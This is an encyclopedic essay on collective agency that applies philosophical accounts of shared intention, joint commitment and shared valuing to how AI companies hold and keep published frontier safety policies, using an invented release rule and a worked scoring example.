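# Collective agency and internal governance in AI companies

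## What it means to say that an AI company has a policy

Collective agency is the capacity of several people to intend, decide and act as a group. People often speak of groups as having attitudes (a court holds, a bank expects, a party wants), and philosophers have spent decades working out what, if anything, makes such sentences true. Since 2023, several companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have published safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Outsiders who want to rely on such a framework need to know whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, can hold a policy and act on it. They also need to understand the company's internal governance, meaning the offices, procedures and rights that determine who makes a decision, who checks it and who can overturn it.

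One invented policy will serve as the example throughout:

> We will not release a model that passes danger threshold T unless safeguard S is in place.

T might be the point at which a model gives a person with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI sets one of its thresholds at roughly this point, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. S might be a filter that blocks such help and has held up against people hired to defeat it. If a company posts the sentence on its website, there are at least four answers to the question of who holds the policy.

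- Most of the staff intend it, and the company's policy is simply what most of its people have in mind.
- The staff have committed themselves to it together, so that each of them owes it to the others to keep to it.
- The leaders share it. A handful of people who decide on releases hold the policy among themselves, and everyone else follows instructions.
- The company itself holds it, as an organisation with its own way of settling what it will do, whatever any one employee privately intends.

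These accounts differ on how a policy could end. If it consists of attitudes held by most staff, a company that doubles its workforce in a year might lose it without anyone deciding to drop it. If it consists of the leadership's attitudes, a new chief executive may be enough to end it. A joint commitment would end only when the people who made it released one another from it, and a policy of the company itself would stand until somebody changed it through the proper procedure.

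Few philosophers in the field accept the sceptical view that a company's intentions are a useful fiction and that nobody actually holds them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives two reasons. First, people hold organisations responsible, in and out of court, for what they meant to do, and do not regard that responsibility as metaphorical. Second, attributing aims to organisations helps observers predict and explain what they do. Neither reason is conclusive, since a false theory can predict well, but together they put the burden of proof on the sceptic.

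### Safety frameworks and the people who act on them

Real frameworks run to many pages. METR divides their contents into nine elements: capability thresholds (the T of the example), security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run it), safeguards on deployment (the S), conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, arrangements for accountability, and a procedure for updating the document. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 contain deployment safeguards, accountability arrangements and an updating procedure. Three of them, from Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA, do not state conditions for halting deployment, which are the main part of the invented policy.

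The practice of publishing a frontier safety policy began with Anthropic, which released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR recorded in August 2024 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also produced detailed policies before the AI Seoul Summit that May. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* states that signatories without a published framework would publish one before the next summit, in France. METR counted twelve companies with a framework by March 2025 and the same number in December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had not published one, including the French developer Mistral and the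 Chinese developer Zhipu, now known as Z.ai.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine leading developers on what the nonprofit and a panel of seven experts could establish by 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued new or fuller frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published none, and the index urged Mistral to publish a full one. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

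Several groups in a company affect whether the sentence about T and S comes true. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Executives decide what to build, how much to spend on testing and when to release. Safety staff design the test for T, run it, and advise on whether S works. Most other employees train models, build products or sell them, and encounter the policy as one step in a release process, if at all. Investors supply money and, depending on the company's legal form, may choose directors. These groups can disagree, and the published document does not always make clear whose view prevails. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's analysis of threats, but the Future of Life Institute notes that leadership can override the group.

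### Intention, policy, prediction and hope

Each of the four answers relies on some notion of intention. The most influential modern account comes from Michael Bratman, a Stanford philosopher who later extended it to people acting together. For Bratman, an intention is a planning state. Someone who intends to do something has settled whether to do it and now reasons about how. According to Bratman (2017), *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, plans pose problems of means and filter out options that would not fit. A company that really intends the example policy has settled that it will not ship dangerous models unprotected. It still has to work out how to measure T and how to build S, and it no longer considers launch dates that fall before S is ready.

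The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes three norms that govern such states. The first, consistency, requires that a person's intentions fit with one another and with what the person believes. Executives violate it if they adopt the policy but also schedule a March launch for a model they expect to pass T, while believing that S cannot be ready before June. The second, means-end coherence, requires anyone who intends an end to also intend the steps they believe are necessary to it. A company cannot withhold models that pass T without finding out which ones do, so a company with the policy and no plan to test is incoherent. The third, stability, requires a person to resist reconsidering their plans, because planning is of little use to someone who reconsiders every plan each day.

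Of these norms, stability matters most for a safety policy, because coherence alone doesn't stop a company from dropping the policy. Bratman now states the coherence norm as a ban on a combination of attitudes (intending the end, believing the step necessary, and not intending the step), which an agent can escape by giving up the end. A company that finds S too expensive therefore restores its coherence as soon as it drops the policy, and it will keep funding S only if it has some resistance to doing so. But stability is also contested. Some philosophers think all these norms reduce to ordinary reasons for action, and others worry that an agent who resists reconsideration will miss moral reasons that have changed. This worry is fair for AI companies, whose models change faster than their policies. None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison claims that its framework is fixed, and METR's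 *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone.

A policy is broader in scope than a single intention. "We will hold this model back until the filter works" concerns one model, while the example policy covers every model that passes T, including models nobody has yet designed. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, calls a policy "a general intention, a personal rule" and gives the example of a diner who resolves to drink only one glass of wine at dinner so that they can work afterwards. When offered a second glass, the diner prefers to drink it just this once, but still prefers the overall pattern of one. Similarly, executives with a finished model and a rival's launch a week away may sincerely want a general practice of waiting for S and also want an exception today.

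Bratman gives two reasons why it would be rational to refuse the exception. First, the policy organises the diner's thought and action over time, whereas the craving concerns only this evening, so the policy better represents where the diner stands. Second, a diner who knows they would regret the second glass has a reason to discount the craving. Bratman also warns against "policy worship". A prior policy creates a presumption in favour of following it, which a clear present preference normally defeats. In this case the presumption holds because the diner expects to regret the second glass.

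The essay leaves open whether these arguments extend to the shared policy of a group or institution. The argument from regret looks weaker for companies. A company that released too early without bad consequences may be glad it did, and the executives who would have regretted a disaster may have left before it happens. The argument from organisation applies better, since people in different departments, hired in different years, need a common rule to plan around.

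The words "we will not release" can also express a prediction. An outside analyst might say nearly the same thing, believing that the company is cautious or that it is nowhere near building a model that passes T. Intentions and predictions are easy to confuse because people often state intentions as forecasts ("I'm going to stay in tonight"), and many philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing one will do it. But if the company has the policy and releases an unprotected model anyway, the analyst was wrong about the world and should revise the forecast, whereas the company's fault lies in what it did. Evidence that the company is likely to give in to commercial pressure gives the analyst a reason to change the prediction, but it gives the company a reason to strengthen its safeguards against giving in.

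Hopes are less constrained than intentions. Metapsychology's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 book of that name, points out that a person can want two incompatible things but cannot rationally intend both, and can want an end without intending any means to it. A company can therefore hope both to be first to market and to wait for S. To tell whether it also intends to wait, we can look for the means it has adopted. METR had counted xAI among the nine companies whose frameworks state conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to deploy. xAI therefore had the wording of a policy but, on Bratman's account, lacked a good part of what would make it an intention.

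### Counting the staff

The simplest of the four answers is that a company has a policy when most of its people do. Philosophers call this kind of view the summative account. In its basic form, a group believes or intends something if and only if all or most of its members do. Margaret Gilbert, whose own theory is based on joint commitment, argued against the summative account in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) and proposed that a group's belief is something its members jointly accept. Two imaginary companies illustrate the problem with the summative account.

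The first company employs a thousand people, all of whom favour the rule about T and S. Nobody has proposed it to the board, the release checklist doesn't include it, and no team measures T. By a simple headcount, this company has the policy, yet it will release its next dangerous model like any other. A defender may object that the summative account requires employees to intend the rule, not just favour it. But that makes the account harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) reports the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's observation that one cannot intend what one takes to be entirely beyond one's control. A payroll clerk can intend to do their own job, but can only want the company to withhold a model, because the clerk doesn't control releases. On a strict summative account, almost no large company would have a release policy.

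Requiring the members' agreement to be common knowledge among them is not enough to fix the account, although it does deal with groups whose members all think the same thing and are afraid to say so. If the company published a staff survey and everyone learned that everyone favours the rule, there would still be no line on the checklist. Gilbert gives another counterexample, in which a company has one committee on its dress code and another on its telephones, and by chance the same people sit on both. They all think spandex unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. The dress code committee may well hold that view as a committee, while the telephone committee holds no view on spandex. The committees have the same members with the same opinions, so something else must explain the difference.

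In the second company, the board has adopted the rule and the executives have written it into the release procedure, but only thirty of the thousand employees have read it. A model passes T before S is ready, so the release manager refuses to sign and the launch slips by three months. The policy has delayed a product, even though a headcount would imply that the company has no policy, since only three per cent of its people know of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme case, in which politicians under pressure from constituents vote for a ban that none of them personally believes in, and the vote still settles the group's position.

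Large organisations routinely work like the second company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a graduate student who is funded because the United States wants to win the space race, but who cares only about a career and a mortgage. The student serves the national aim without sharing it. Many engineers at an AI company may serve its safety framework in the same way. Some people still have to know the policy and act on it, and who they are matters far more than how many there are. If the release manager had been among the 970 who never read the rule, the model would have shipped.

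Some accounts make a group's belief depend on how many of its members hold it. Angelo Corlett has defended the simple summative account against Gilbert's examples, and Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, rejects that account but still requires a sufficient majority of members to hold the belief. This requirement has some appeal for group belief but much less for a release policy, since thirty informed employees were enough in the second company.

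Observing what people do doesn't settle the matter either. John Searle, another American philosopher, asks us to imagine people scattered around a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. He then asks us to imagine them making exactly the same movements as members of a dance company performing a piece in the park. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle locates the difference in intention. Each dancer runs as part of something that *we* are doing, whereas each person in the first scene runs only to get out of the rain.

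A policy of restraint is even harder to identify from outside than a policy of action. Two AI companies might each have never released an unprotected model that passes capability test T. One tests every model and has twice held back a launch, while the other has never managed to build a model that passes. Their release records will match until the second company builds one, even though only the first has shown that it acts on a policy.

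People can behave alike and have matching intentions without sharing a policy. You and I might each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and know of each other's intention, without intending to visit it together. Similarly, two executives might separately resolve to block any unprotected release. They may never discuss what counts as passing T, and neither has made a commitment to the other. Their resolutions lack the connection that a shared policy requires, and Bratman and Gilbert disagree about what that connection is.

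## Shared intention and joint commitment: two accounts of acting together

Two executives who have each resolved to block unprotected releases still need something to connect their resolutions. Bratman thinks the connection consists of ordinary intentions, with each person's intention referring to the other's and depending on it. Gilbert thinks no arrangement of personal intentions is enough, and that the two executives must create a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone. The two philosophers have developed these positions over more than three decades and debated them at a symposium in 2021. Both start from very small groups, usually two people on a trip or a walk, so it is an open question how much either theory can explain about a company.

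### Bratman's five building blocks

Bratman's guiding idea is that people who can plan their own lives already have most of what they need to act together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he asks what else two people need to share an intention to travel to Boston, and he gives a five-part answer.

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston. "Travel together" has a thin meaning here that would also fit two people who happen to be on the same plane. If it already meant travelling as a joint undertaking, the account would be circular.
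2. Each intends that the trip come about partly through the other's intention. Bratman says that such intentions interlock. This rules out a traveller who plans to get the other to Boston by throwing them into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that they travel by way of sub-plans that mesh, and that they respond to each other along the way. Sub-plans mesh when the two people can carry out all of them together. If one has booked a morning flight and the other an evening flight, somebody has to rebook.
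4. Each person's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. Bratman calls this persistence interdependence. It may hold because the trip is no fun alone, because each needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they have exchanged promises.
5. All of this is largely out in the open, so that each has evidence of what the other intends.

The norms that govern one person's plans then produce coordination between two people. Suppose I intend that we both get to Boston, and you need help with your luggage. Means-end coherence puts pressure on me to help you, and consistency rules out my doing anything that would keep you off the plane. Neither of us needs a new kind of mental state, and we can have different reasons for going.

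Bratman claims only that these conditions are sufficient. If people who meet them share an intention, acting together can arise from individual planning, even if other people act together in some other way. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, accepts Bratman's main conclusions but argues that shared intention requires less. Saboteurs ordered not to contact one another can carry out a mission together without responding to each other along the way. Two people who paint a house from opposite sides still paint it together if one of them misunderstands where to start.

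Some mesh seems necessary, and Ludwig gives the example of two mafia members from rival families. Each has orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York, and each knows the other's plan. Their plans agree up to the point where they meet in a deserted lot, but there each expects to overpower the other, so they don't share an intention to go to New York. Two executives could likewise agree on every step of testing for T while each plans to take over the release decision once the results are in.

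### Whether one person can intend what "we" do

In *How To Share An Intention*, the philosopher David Velleman (1997) argues that an intention settles a question, and that one person can settle only what is up to that person. This raises a problem for two people of equal standing who want to lift a heavy sofa together. If I decide that *we* will lift it, I have apparently decided whether you will lift your end, which leaves you nothing to decide. If I leave your end up to you, I haven't settled that we will lift the sofa. If we both intend that we will lift it, we seem to need "more discretion than there is to go around". A boss can intend what "we" will do because the staff will comply, but people who share an intention are supposed to form it as equals.

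Bratman's reply relies on persistence interdependence. If I have good reason to think that you will intend the trip as long as I do, then my intending it can settle that we will go. This still leaves you free to choose, and your intention can settle the matter in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to intending to work on one's tan at the beach this afternoon, which a person can do if they can reasonably predict sunshine. Some philosophers doubt that predicting a partner's behaviour in this way is compatible with treating them as a partner. In a footnote to the same paper, Velleman concedes that Bratman has refuted the objection, and he keeps only the weaker point that "we" intentions raise the problem of shared discretion in a new form that still needs solving. But Bratman's solution works only where each person's intention affects the other's.

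Velleman's own solution is a spoken exchange. One person says "I will if you will", the other says the same, and together they have made a single public decision that amounts to "we will". One worry is that if each commitment depends on the other, both people could just as reasonably do nothing. Velleman took the idea from Gilbert's early work, but Gilbert rejects this conditional reading of her view.

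### Gilbert's joint commitment

*Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990) begins with Sue, who is out for a walk when Jack starts walking beside her. Each would like the other to stay. Gilbert argues that they are not yet walking together, even if each tells the other of this wish. If Jack draws ahead, Sue may be disappointed, but she isn't entitled to complain. If Jack had first asked to join her and Sue had said she would like some company, she could tell him with some impatience to slow down, and both would understand that she was entitled to do so.

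Gilbert's explanation is that the exchange created a joint commitment. According to *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022), in the basic case two people create one when each openly expresses readiness for it and each knows that the other has done so. They always commit to doing something "as a body", in a broad sense of "do" that includes endorsing a goal and accepting a belief or a rule. To endorse a goal as a body, they must together speak and act as a single person who endorsed it would. Gilbert doesn't think this creates a group mind, and *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015) explicitly denies that it creates a new centre of consciousness.

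A personal decision constrains the person who made it until they change their mind, which they can do at any time. Someone who decides to have lunch at a certain café and absent-mindedly walks the other way has made a mistake, even if the decision was a whim. A joint commitment constrains people in a similar way, but all the parties must take part in ending it unless they have some special understanding.

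Each party also owes it to the others to conform. If José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José stops, Marta has the standing to demand that he go on and to rebuke him if he doesn't. Gilbert traces this standing to Marta's part in determining what José ought to do. When she demands it, she is in a sense demanding something of her own. She can have this standing without being justified in using it. If José looks unwell, for example, she should probably ask what is wrong before she demands anything.

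Two further features of the account are relevant to a company's policy. First, people can have a collective goal that none of them personally wants to reach. Marta may plan to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José may plan to complain about his knee, but getting to the bank remains their goal until they give it up together. Second, people can authorise someone to commit them. If Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go", and he agrees, his choice commits them both. Gilbert calls such cases non-basic because they depend on an earlier joint commitment to let one person decide or to follow a procedure.

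### Quitting, coercion and rebuke

Gilbert mainly objects that the agents in Bratman's account can simply quit. In her reply to his lecture, she imagines a customer named Dee who wants to buy human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up the steps to her house. The Bratman firm offers creatures with interlocking, interdependent intentions. Dee notices that each creature still controls its own intentions, so it could change its mind and leave. The firm offers to add a moral sense, but it cannot guarantee that a creature would feel obliged to stay if it took up the ideas of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest. Dee buys from the Gilbert firm, whose creatures understand that they cannot cancel a joint commitment alone and that they risk a rebuke if they break it.

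The story is a little unfair to Bratman. His planning norms include stability, so an agent who drops a shared plan for no reason can be criticized as irrational. Gilbert's creatures can also put down their end of the table, since a commitment does not physically stop anyone from quitting. The two philosophers disagree about what the quitter has done wrong. Bratman holds that a person who quits without good reason has failed as a planner and has wronged the others only if some moral principle applies. Gilbert holds that someone who quits without the others' agreement has failed to give them something they were owed, whatever morality requires.

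Bratman argues that this kind of obligation isn't built into acting together. He questions whether two people owe each other anything when they walk together briefly, when they torture someone together, or when one has coerced or deceived the other into taking part. He also imagines two readers of Ayn Rand who share an intention but insist that neither has any obligations to the other. They could still play in the same string quartet, each adjusting to the other's playing because each intends that they play the piece. Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to one another, but he thinks these come from moral principles, such as the principle that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created.

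Gilbert replies that these obligations are not moral. Two people raiding a village together each have the standing to demand that the other do his share of the looting, although neither should make such a demand or comply with it. She holds that the obligations exist even when one participant has coerced the other. Her reply makes the view consistent but the obligation harder to understand, because it becomes a claim that morality may forbid anyone to press or honour.

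Critics have asked where such a claim could come from. Miller points out in *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's book of the same name, that announcing one's readiness to commit isn't the same as committing, so it is unclear how two such announcements produce a commitment. He adds that where people have made an agreement, the agreement already explains what they owe each other. Gilbert would answer this second point by saying that agreements are themselves joint commitments.

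Miller also describes two strangers locked in adjacent hotel rooms, with no way to communicate and a chocolate dispenser in the wall between them. The dispenser works only if each inserts a key within five minutes, and both know this. Each inserts the key and gets a chocolate bar. Miller considers this a joint action, even though neither stranger has expressed readiness for anything or owes the other anything. A defender of Gilbert could deny that the strangers act together, since each may only be making use of the other's predictable desire for chocolate.

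The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records the objection that Gilbert's account is circular, because two people who express their readiness to each other already seem to be doing something together. She could reply that they perform two separate acts of communication, but then Miller's question about how two separate acts create one commitment becomes more pressing.

The other objection is that the rule against leaving unilaterally is too strict. Gilbert softens it by treating it as a default. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together on the understanding that they'll do so only as long as it suits them both, either can stop at any time. Gilbert also allows that a person may be justified, all things considered, in breaking a commitment the others won't release them from. The philosopher Abraham Roth would go further, letting each participant revise a shared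 intention alone when circumstances change. The others would accept the revision unless they thought it was a mistake. An AI company might need that freedom if new evidence showed that threshold T was in the wrong place. But an executive under pressure to launch could also describe a competitor's release as a change of circumstances.

Psychologists and philosophers have studied whether other people share Gilbert's intuitions, which matters for her theory because she holds that people who act together understand what they owe one another. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested a case of hers about two hikers, Ned and Olive. They plan to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up, each secretly decides to go only halfway. When a friend asks how far they are going, Olive says their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's statement is true,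 because the two have not rescinded their plan. Bratman holds that they no longer have a shared intention once Ned has changed his mind.

In the first experiment, 92 participants rated the accuracy of Olive's statement on a five-point scale. The average was 4.56 when the hikers still meant to reach the top and 2.43 when both had secretly given up. It was 2.86 when Olive and Ned had never made a plan together and merely met on the path. Gilbert's view predicts similar ratings for the first two versions and a lower one for the third. A second experiment, in which Olive said "We will walk to the top of the hill", gave almost the same averages. Ratings of whether the hikers had an obligation to reach the top did not differ significantly between versions in either experiment.

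These results count against Gilbert's claim about what people ordinarily understand, but they don't settle the dispute. As Michael and Butterfill acknowledge, participants may not use words like "intention" and "obligation" in Gilbert's sense, and a casual hike may be too trivial to make anyone think of obligations. An earlier study by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggested that people expect a partner to give notice before quitting but not to ask permission. Löhr objected that the study set a higher bar for permission by asking whether people "have to" ask for it, but only whether they "should" give notice.

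### Five founders adopt the policy

Suppose the five founders of an AI company adopt the example policy at a meeting. One is chief executive, and the others run research, engineering, security and sales. Bratman's conditions fit them well. Each intends that the five of them hold back any model that passes T until S is in place, and intends that this happen through the others' intentions as well. A security founder who planned to get the same result by secretly locking the others out of the servers would not share that intention. If the research founder needs six weeks to test for T and the sales founder has promised customers the model in four, their sub-plans don't mesh and they have to change one of the dates. The founders can still have different motives, since one may be afraid of a biological attack and another of a lawsuit.

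Persistence interdependence is more awkward. If any founder can release a model alone, the other four have little reason to hold it back once one has decided to ship, so their intentions do depend on one another. This is a weakness in a safety policy, because one person's change of mind gives everyone else a reason to give up.

If a release instead requires three votes, the policy is safer, but no single founder's intention is decisive. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, makes the same point about three friends who are each happy to throw a party if at least one other helps. None of them can settle whether the party will happen, so on Bratman's account it seems that none can intend that the three of them throw it. Shapiro replies on Bratman's behalf that if one friend drops out, the other two must form a new intention that refers only to them. The reply works for a group this small,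 but it seems technical in the founders' case, because if one founder dropped out, the other four would still be holding back the same model for the same reason.

On Gilbert's account, the founders are jointly committed once each has openly agreed to the policy in front of the others. If the sales founder later offers a customer an unprotected model, any of the other four can demand that the sales founder withdraw the offer. They need only cite the agreement made at the meeting, without first proving that this sale would be dangerous. By default, four founders can't drop the policy while the fifth objects, though they could if all five had accepted from the start that a majority decides.

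The two accounts disagree about a case in which all five founders privately decide to ship regardless of the test results, and each waits for somebody else to raise the subject. When a reporter asks, the chief executive says that the company's policy is to wait for S. Gilbert would count the policy as still in force, whereas Bratman would say that the founders no longer share the intention. Bratman's account is better for predicting the next release, since the commitment won't delay a launch if nobody intends to honour it. But Gilbert's account can explain why any founder could still object on launch day that the group never agreed to drop the policy.

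### A company of thousands

Suppose the company has grown to four thousand employees, most of whom will never meet. Bratman sets larger groups aside in his lecture, saying only that interlocking and interdependence become more complicated in them. Shapiro argues that interdependence fails altogether. Most of Microsoft's employees don't know one another, and a person's intentions can't depend on those of a colleague they have never heard of. So an engineer at the AI company can't settle, by intending it, that all four thousand employees will hold back a model. Bratman's answer to Velleman doesn't help, because it assumes that each participant's intention influences the others'.

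Many of the staff may also be indifferent to the policy. In Shapiro's example, Abel hires Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to repaint it. Each agrees to do what Abel tells him for a fixed sum. When Charlie threatens to quit halfway, Baker doesn't mind, because he will get his money either way. Neither man intends that they paint the house, yet Shapiro thinks they paint it together intentionally if Charlie stays and they finish the job. He considers Gilbert's account too demanding as well, since neither man is committed to painting the house "as a body".

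An employee who tests models for T only because it is their job is in Baker's position. Such indifference is a problem even if everyone does their job well. Baker does nothing about Charlie's threat to leave, and a tester who doesn't care about the policy may not report that another team has failed to build S.

New hires are a particular problem for Gilbert's account. Someone who joins in the company's sixth year took no part in the founders' meeting. They sign a contract and perhaps attend a training session on the safety framework, but the contract is with their employer, and it is hard to read it as telling four thousand colleagues that they are ready to be jointly committed with them. Gilbert's non-basic case may help, since employees could have openly accepted that the executives will set release policy for all of them. She also allows that the parties to a joint commitment may not know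 of one another as individuals. But many employees have probably agreed only to do their own jobs. Gilbert doubts that the population of the United States clearly forms a social group in her sense. She could say the same of a very large company, but she would then need another explanation of how it can have a policy.

A company's policy also allows more dissent than a joint trip does. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, considers a person who says "We intend to go to Vegas by car" but refuses to drive, knowing that the only other traveller can't drive. That person's plans are incoherent. But a philosopher can coherently say that the department intends to hire a certain candidate and that they personally will do everything they can to prevent it. An AI company's employee can likewise say, "We don't release models like this without the filter, and I'm trying to get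 that rule scrapped."

Shapiro proposes that shared plans explain large-scale action. A plan is shared when someone designs it, at least in part, so that the members of a group can do something together, and each member accepts it. To accept it, members must commit to doing their own parts and letting the others do theirs. They needn't know the whole plan, but they must be able to find out the parts that concern them and the people they deal with. They must also settle their conflicts peacefully and openly, which they can do by deferring to someone in authority. In Shapiro's example, friends sailing from New York to Nova Scotia coordinate so badly in storms that they appoint a captain for their next trip. The captain gives orders to make everyone's sub-plans mesh, so the crew doesn't have to negotiate in bad weather.

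This account suits a large AI company much better. The release procedure is the plan, and the people who test for T, build S and approve launches each carry out a part of it. Shapiro regards Bratman's model as a special case for groups whose members work out the plan themselves, as the five founders did. But whoever has authority over the plan can also change it, so an order to launch without S could override the policy as effectively as an earlier order had enforced it. Whether the policy holds therefore depends largely on who may give such orders and how. Bratman addresses this question in his later theory of institutions through rules of procedure.

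### Who can end the policy, and what outsiders can claim

If all four thousand employees are parties to the commitment and have no special understanding about how to end it, Gilbert's view of rescission has the strange consequence that a single employee on leave could keep the policy in force against everyone else's wishes. More plausibly, staff who accept the policy also accept that the board or the executives may change it, so those leaders could rescind it on everyone's behalf. Employees would have standing to demand that the company follow the policy while it remained in force, but the joint commitment would give them no ground for complaint if the leaders ended it in the accepted way.

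Alternatively, only the leaders may be parties. By default, all of them would have to agree to end the policy, which protects it against a single executive who changes their mind. This requirement protects the policy less against turnover. Gilbert accepts the sociologist Georg Simmel's point that a group of three or more can survive the loss of any one member. But successors who never expressed their readiness would not be parties in the basic case, and if all the original leaders left, the commitment might not bind anyone still at the company. The company could reduce this risk by asking each new executive to accept the policy in front of the others when they start.

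People outside the company may suffer most if it releases an unprotected model, but a joint commitment among its staff gives them no standing to object. A bystander who sees José stop on the way to the bank isn't obviously in a position to demand that he keep walking. Roth makes the related point that when one participant criticises another, the criticism is part of what they are doing together, whereas an outsider who says the same thing may be told "Mind your own business." A member of the public could still condemn the release on moral grounds, but could not complain as a party to the policy. Outsiders would gain that position by making an agreement with the company. Gilbert treats agreements as joint commitments, so if the company had agreed with a government to wait for S, the government could demand that it wait, and by default the company could not cancel the agreement alone. A policy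 posted on a website is not in itself an agreement with its readers, although a company can also make a pledge to them.

On Bratman's account, a shared intention doesn't in itself create obligations to anyone. But the moral principles he relies on can protect people who take no part in the shared activity. If the company publishes its policy so that customers and regulators will rely on it, and they do, it has deliberately created expectations and may owe it to them to meet those expectations. Gilbert could accept this as a moral obligation, separate from anything the staff owe one another. On both accounts, the outsiders' claim would depend on what the company had led them to expect, and it could survive even if the founders all released one another from the policy.

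## Shared valuing: giving the same considerations weight

The example policy specifies what a company should do when a model passes T and S is missing, but it doesn't cover many release decisions. A model may score just below T, or pass T with a safeguard that failed a handful of tests. The people in the release meeting then have to weigh the danger against lost revenue and a rival's launch date without guidance from the policy. A company that values safety would presumably give the danger a lot of weight. But its staff may disagree about how great the danger is and why it matters, so it isn't obvious what would make it true that the company values safety.

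In a 2004 essay, *Shared Valuing and Frameworks for Practical Reasoning*, Bratman proposed that a group values something when its members share a policy of giving it weight in their joint deliberation. Such a policy is itself a shared intention, with the same interlocking structure as the five founders' agreement to hold back a certain kind of model, but it concerns how people reason. Those who share it intend to treat a certain kind of fact as a reason whenever they decide something together.

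### Weighing, judging and wanting

The idea is easiest to see in one person. *Social Glue and Norms of Sociality* (Copp, 2015) discusses a case that Bratman takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between joining the Free French and staying at home to care for his mother. His values don't settle which matters more. He can still decide to give the Free French more weight in his later choices, even though he has learned nothing new about the worth of either. Copp adds that a person's policies can differ from their judgments. Someone who thinks jazz is musically inferior to classical music may have a settled policy of listening to jazz without being any less self-governing.

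Members of a group can also agree in their judgments without giving the same considerations the same weight. *What is Collective Deliberation?* (Xiromeriti, 2025) describes people who all agree about what an industrial development would do to the environment but disagree about whether this should count for more than the expected profits. Conversely, a committee on AIDS prevention can share a policy of favouring medical considerations and keeping religious ones out of the discussion, even if some members are devout and think the religious considerations important.

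Wanting something is also different from giving it weight. Every director of an AI company may want its models to be safe and to sell, but neither desire commits a director to raising safety in a meeting or to accepting it as a reason when a colleague raises it. If the directors share a policy of giving safety weight, and one of them reports that the filter failed four tests out of fifty, the others can argue that four is tolerable, but they can't dismiss the failures as irrelevant without going against the policy.

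People can share a policy about weights for different reasons. In Xiromeriti's example, a business board agrees to raise wages. One member expects higher productivity, another has socialist ideals, and a third thinks there is a moral obligation to help others. The reasons can even be opposed. Suppose one director wants safety to weigh heavily because they think the whole field ought to slow down, and another wants the same because they expect a reputation for care to help the company grow faster. Neither wants the outcome the other hopes for, but both can treat a failed safeguard as a strong reason to wait, and they can decide about this month's model without first agreeing on the future of AI.

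Westlund's *Deciding Together* sets a more demanding standard for joint deliberation. People must accept certain reasons as applying to them as a group, and each must also care whether the others' motives for accepting those reasons express a concern for one another that isn't merely instrumental. This standard seems right for a couple deciding where to live, but an executive committee would rarely meet it, and Bratman's account doesn't require it to.

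It matters whether the directors deliberate or bargain. Xiromeriti, drawing on Westlund, says that people who bargain each work out what the others might accept, whereas people who deliberate must justify their claims by what counts as a reason for the group. If the head of safety gets two more weeks of testing by agreeing to support a larger marketing budget, the company has tested more without giving safety any weight. Deliberation doesn't require everyone to be sincere, however. A sales director who doesn't care about safety but has to argue that an early launch would be safe enough must at least produce some evidence about safety.

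Copp raises a difficulty for Bratman's claim that people who follow the norms of individual planning will normally also keep their shared plans coherent. A person can join in pursuing a goal they don't value while having a personal policy of pursuing goals incompatible with it. For example, a director who puts growth first in every other part of life would become more consistent by abandoning the shared policy on safety. Bratman can therefore explain how people with opposed reasons come to give the same considerations weight, but he offers less assurance that they will continue to do so.

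### Scoring a release meeting twice

Suppose a model has scored just below T and the directors are considering three options. They score each option from 0 to 10 on revenue, speed (how soon customers get the model) and safety, then multiply each score by its weight and add the results. The first set of weights gives revenue 50 per cent, speed 30 and safety 20, and the second gives them 25, 15 and 60.

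| Option | Revenue | Speed | Safety | Total, first weights | Total, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 | 10 | 3 | **8.10** | 5.55 |
| Release to vetted customers first | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Wait eight weeks and test again | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4.40 | **6.70** |

Releasing now scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.1 under the first weights, well ahead of the other options. Under the second weights it scores lowest, so the company waits. The directors can agree on every score in the table and still make opposite decisions, depending on which weights they share.

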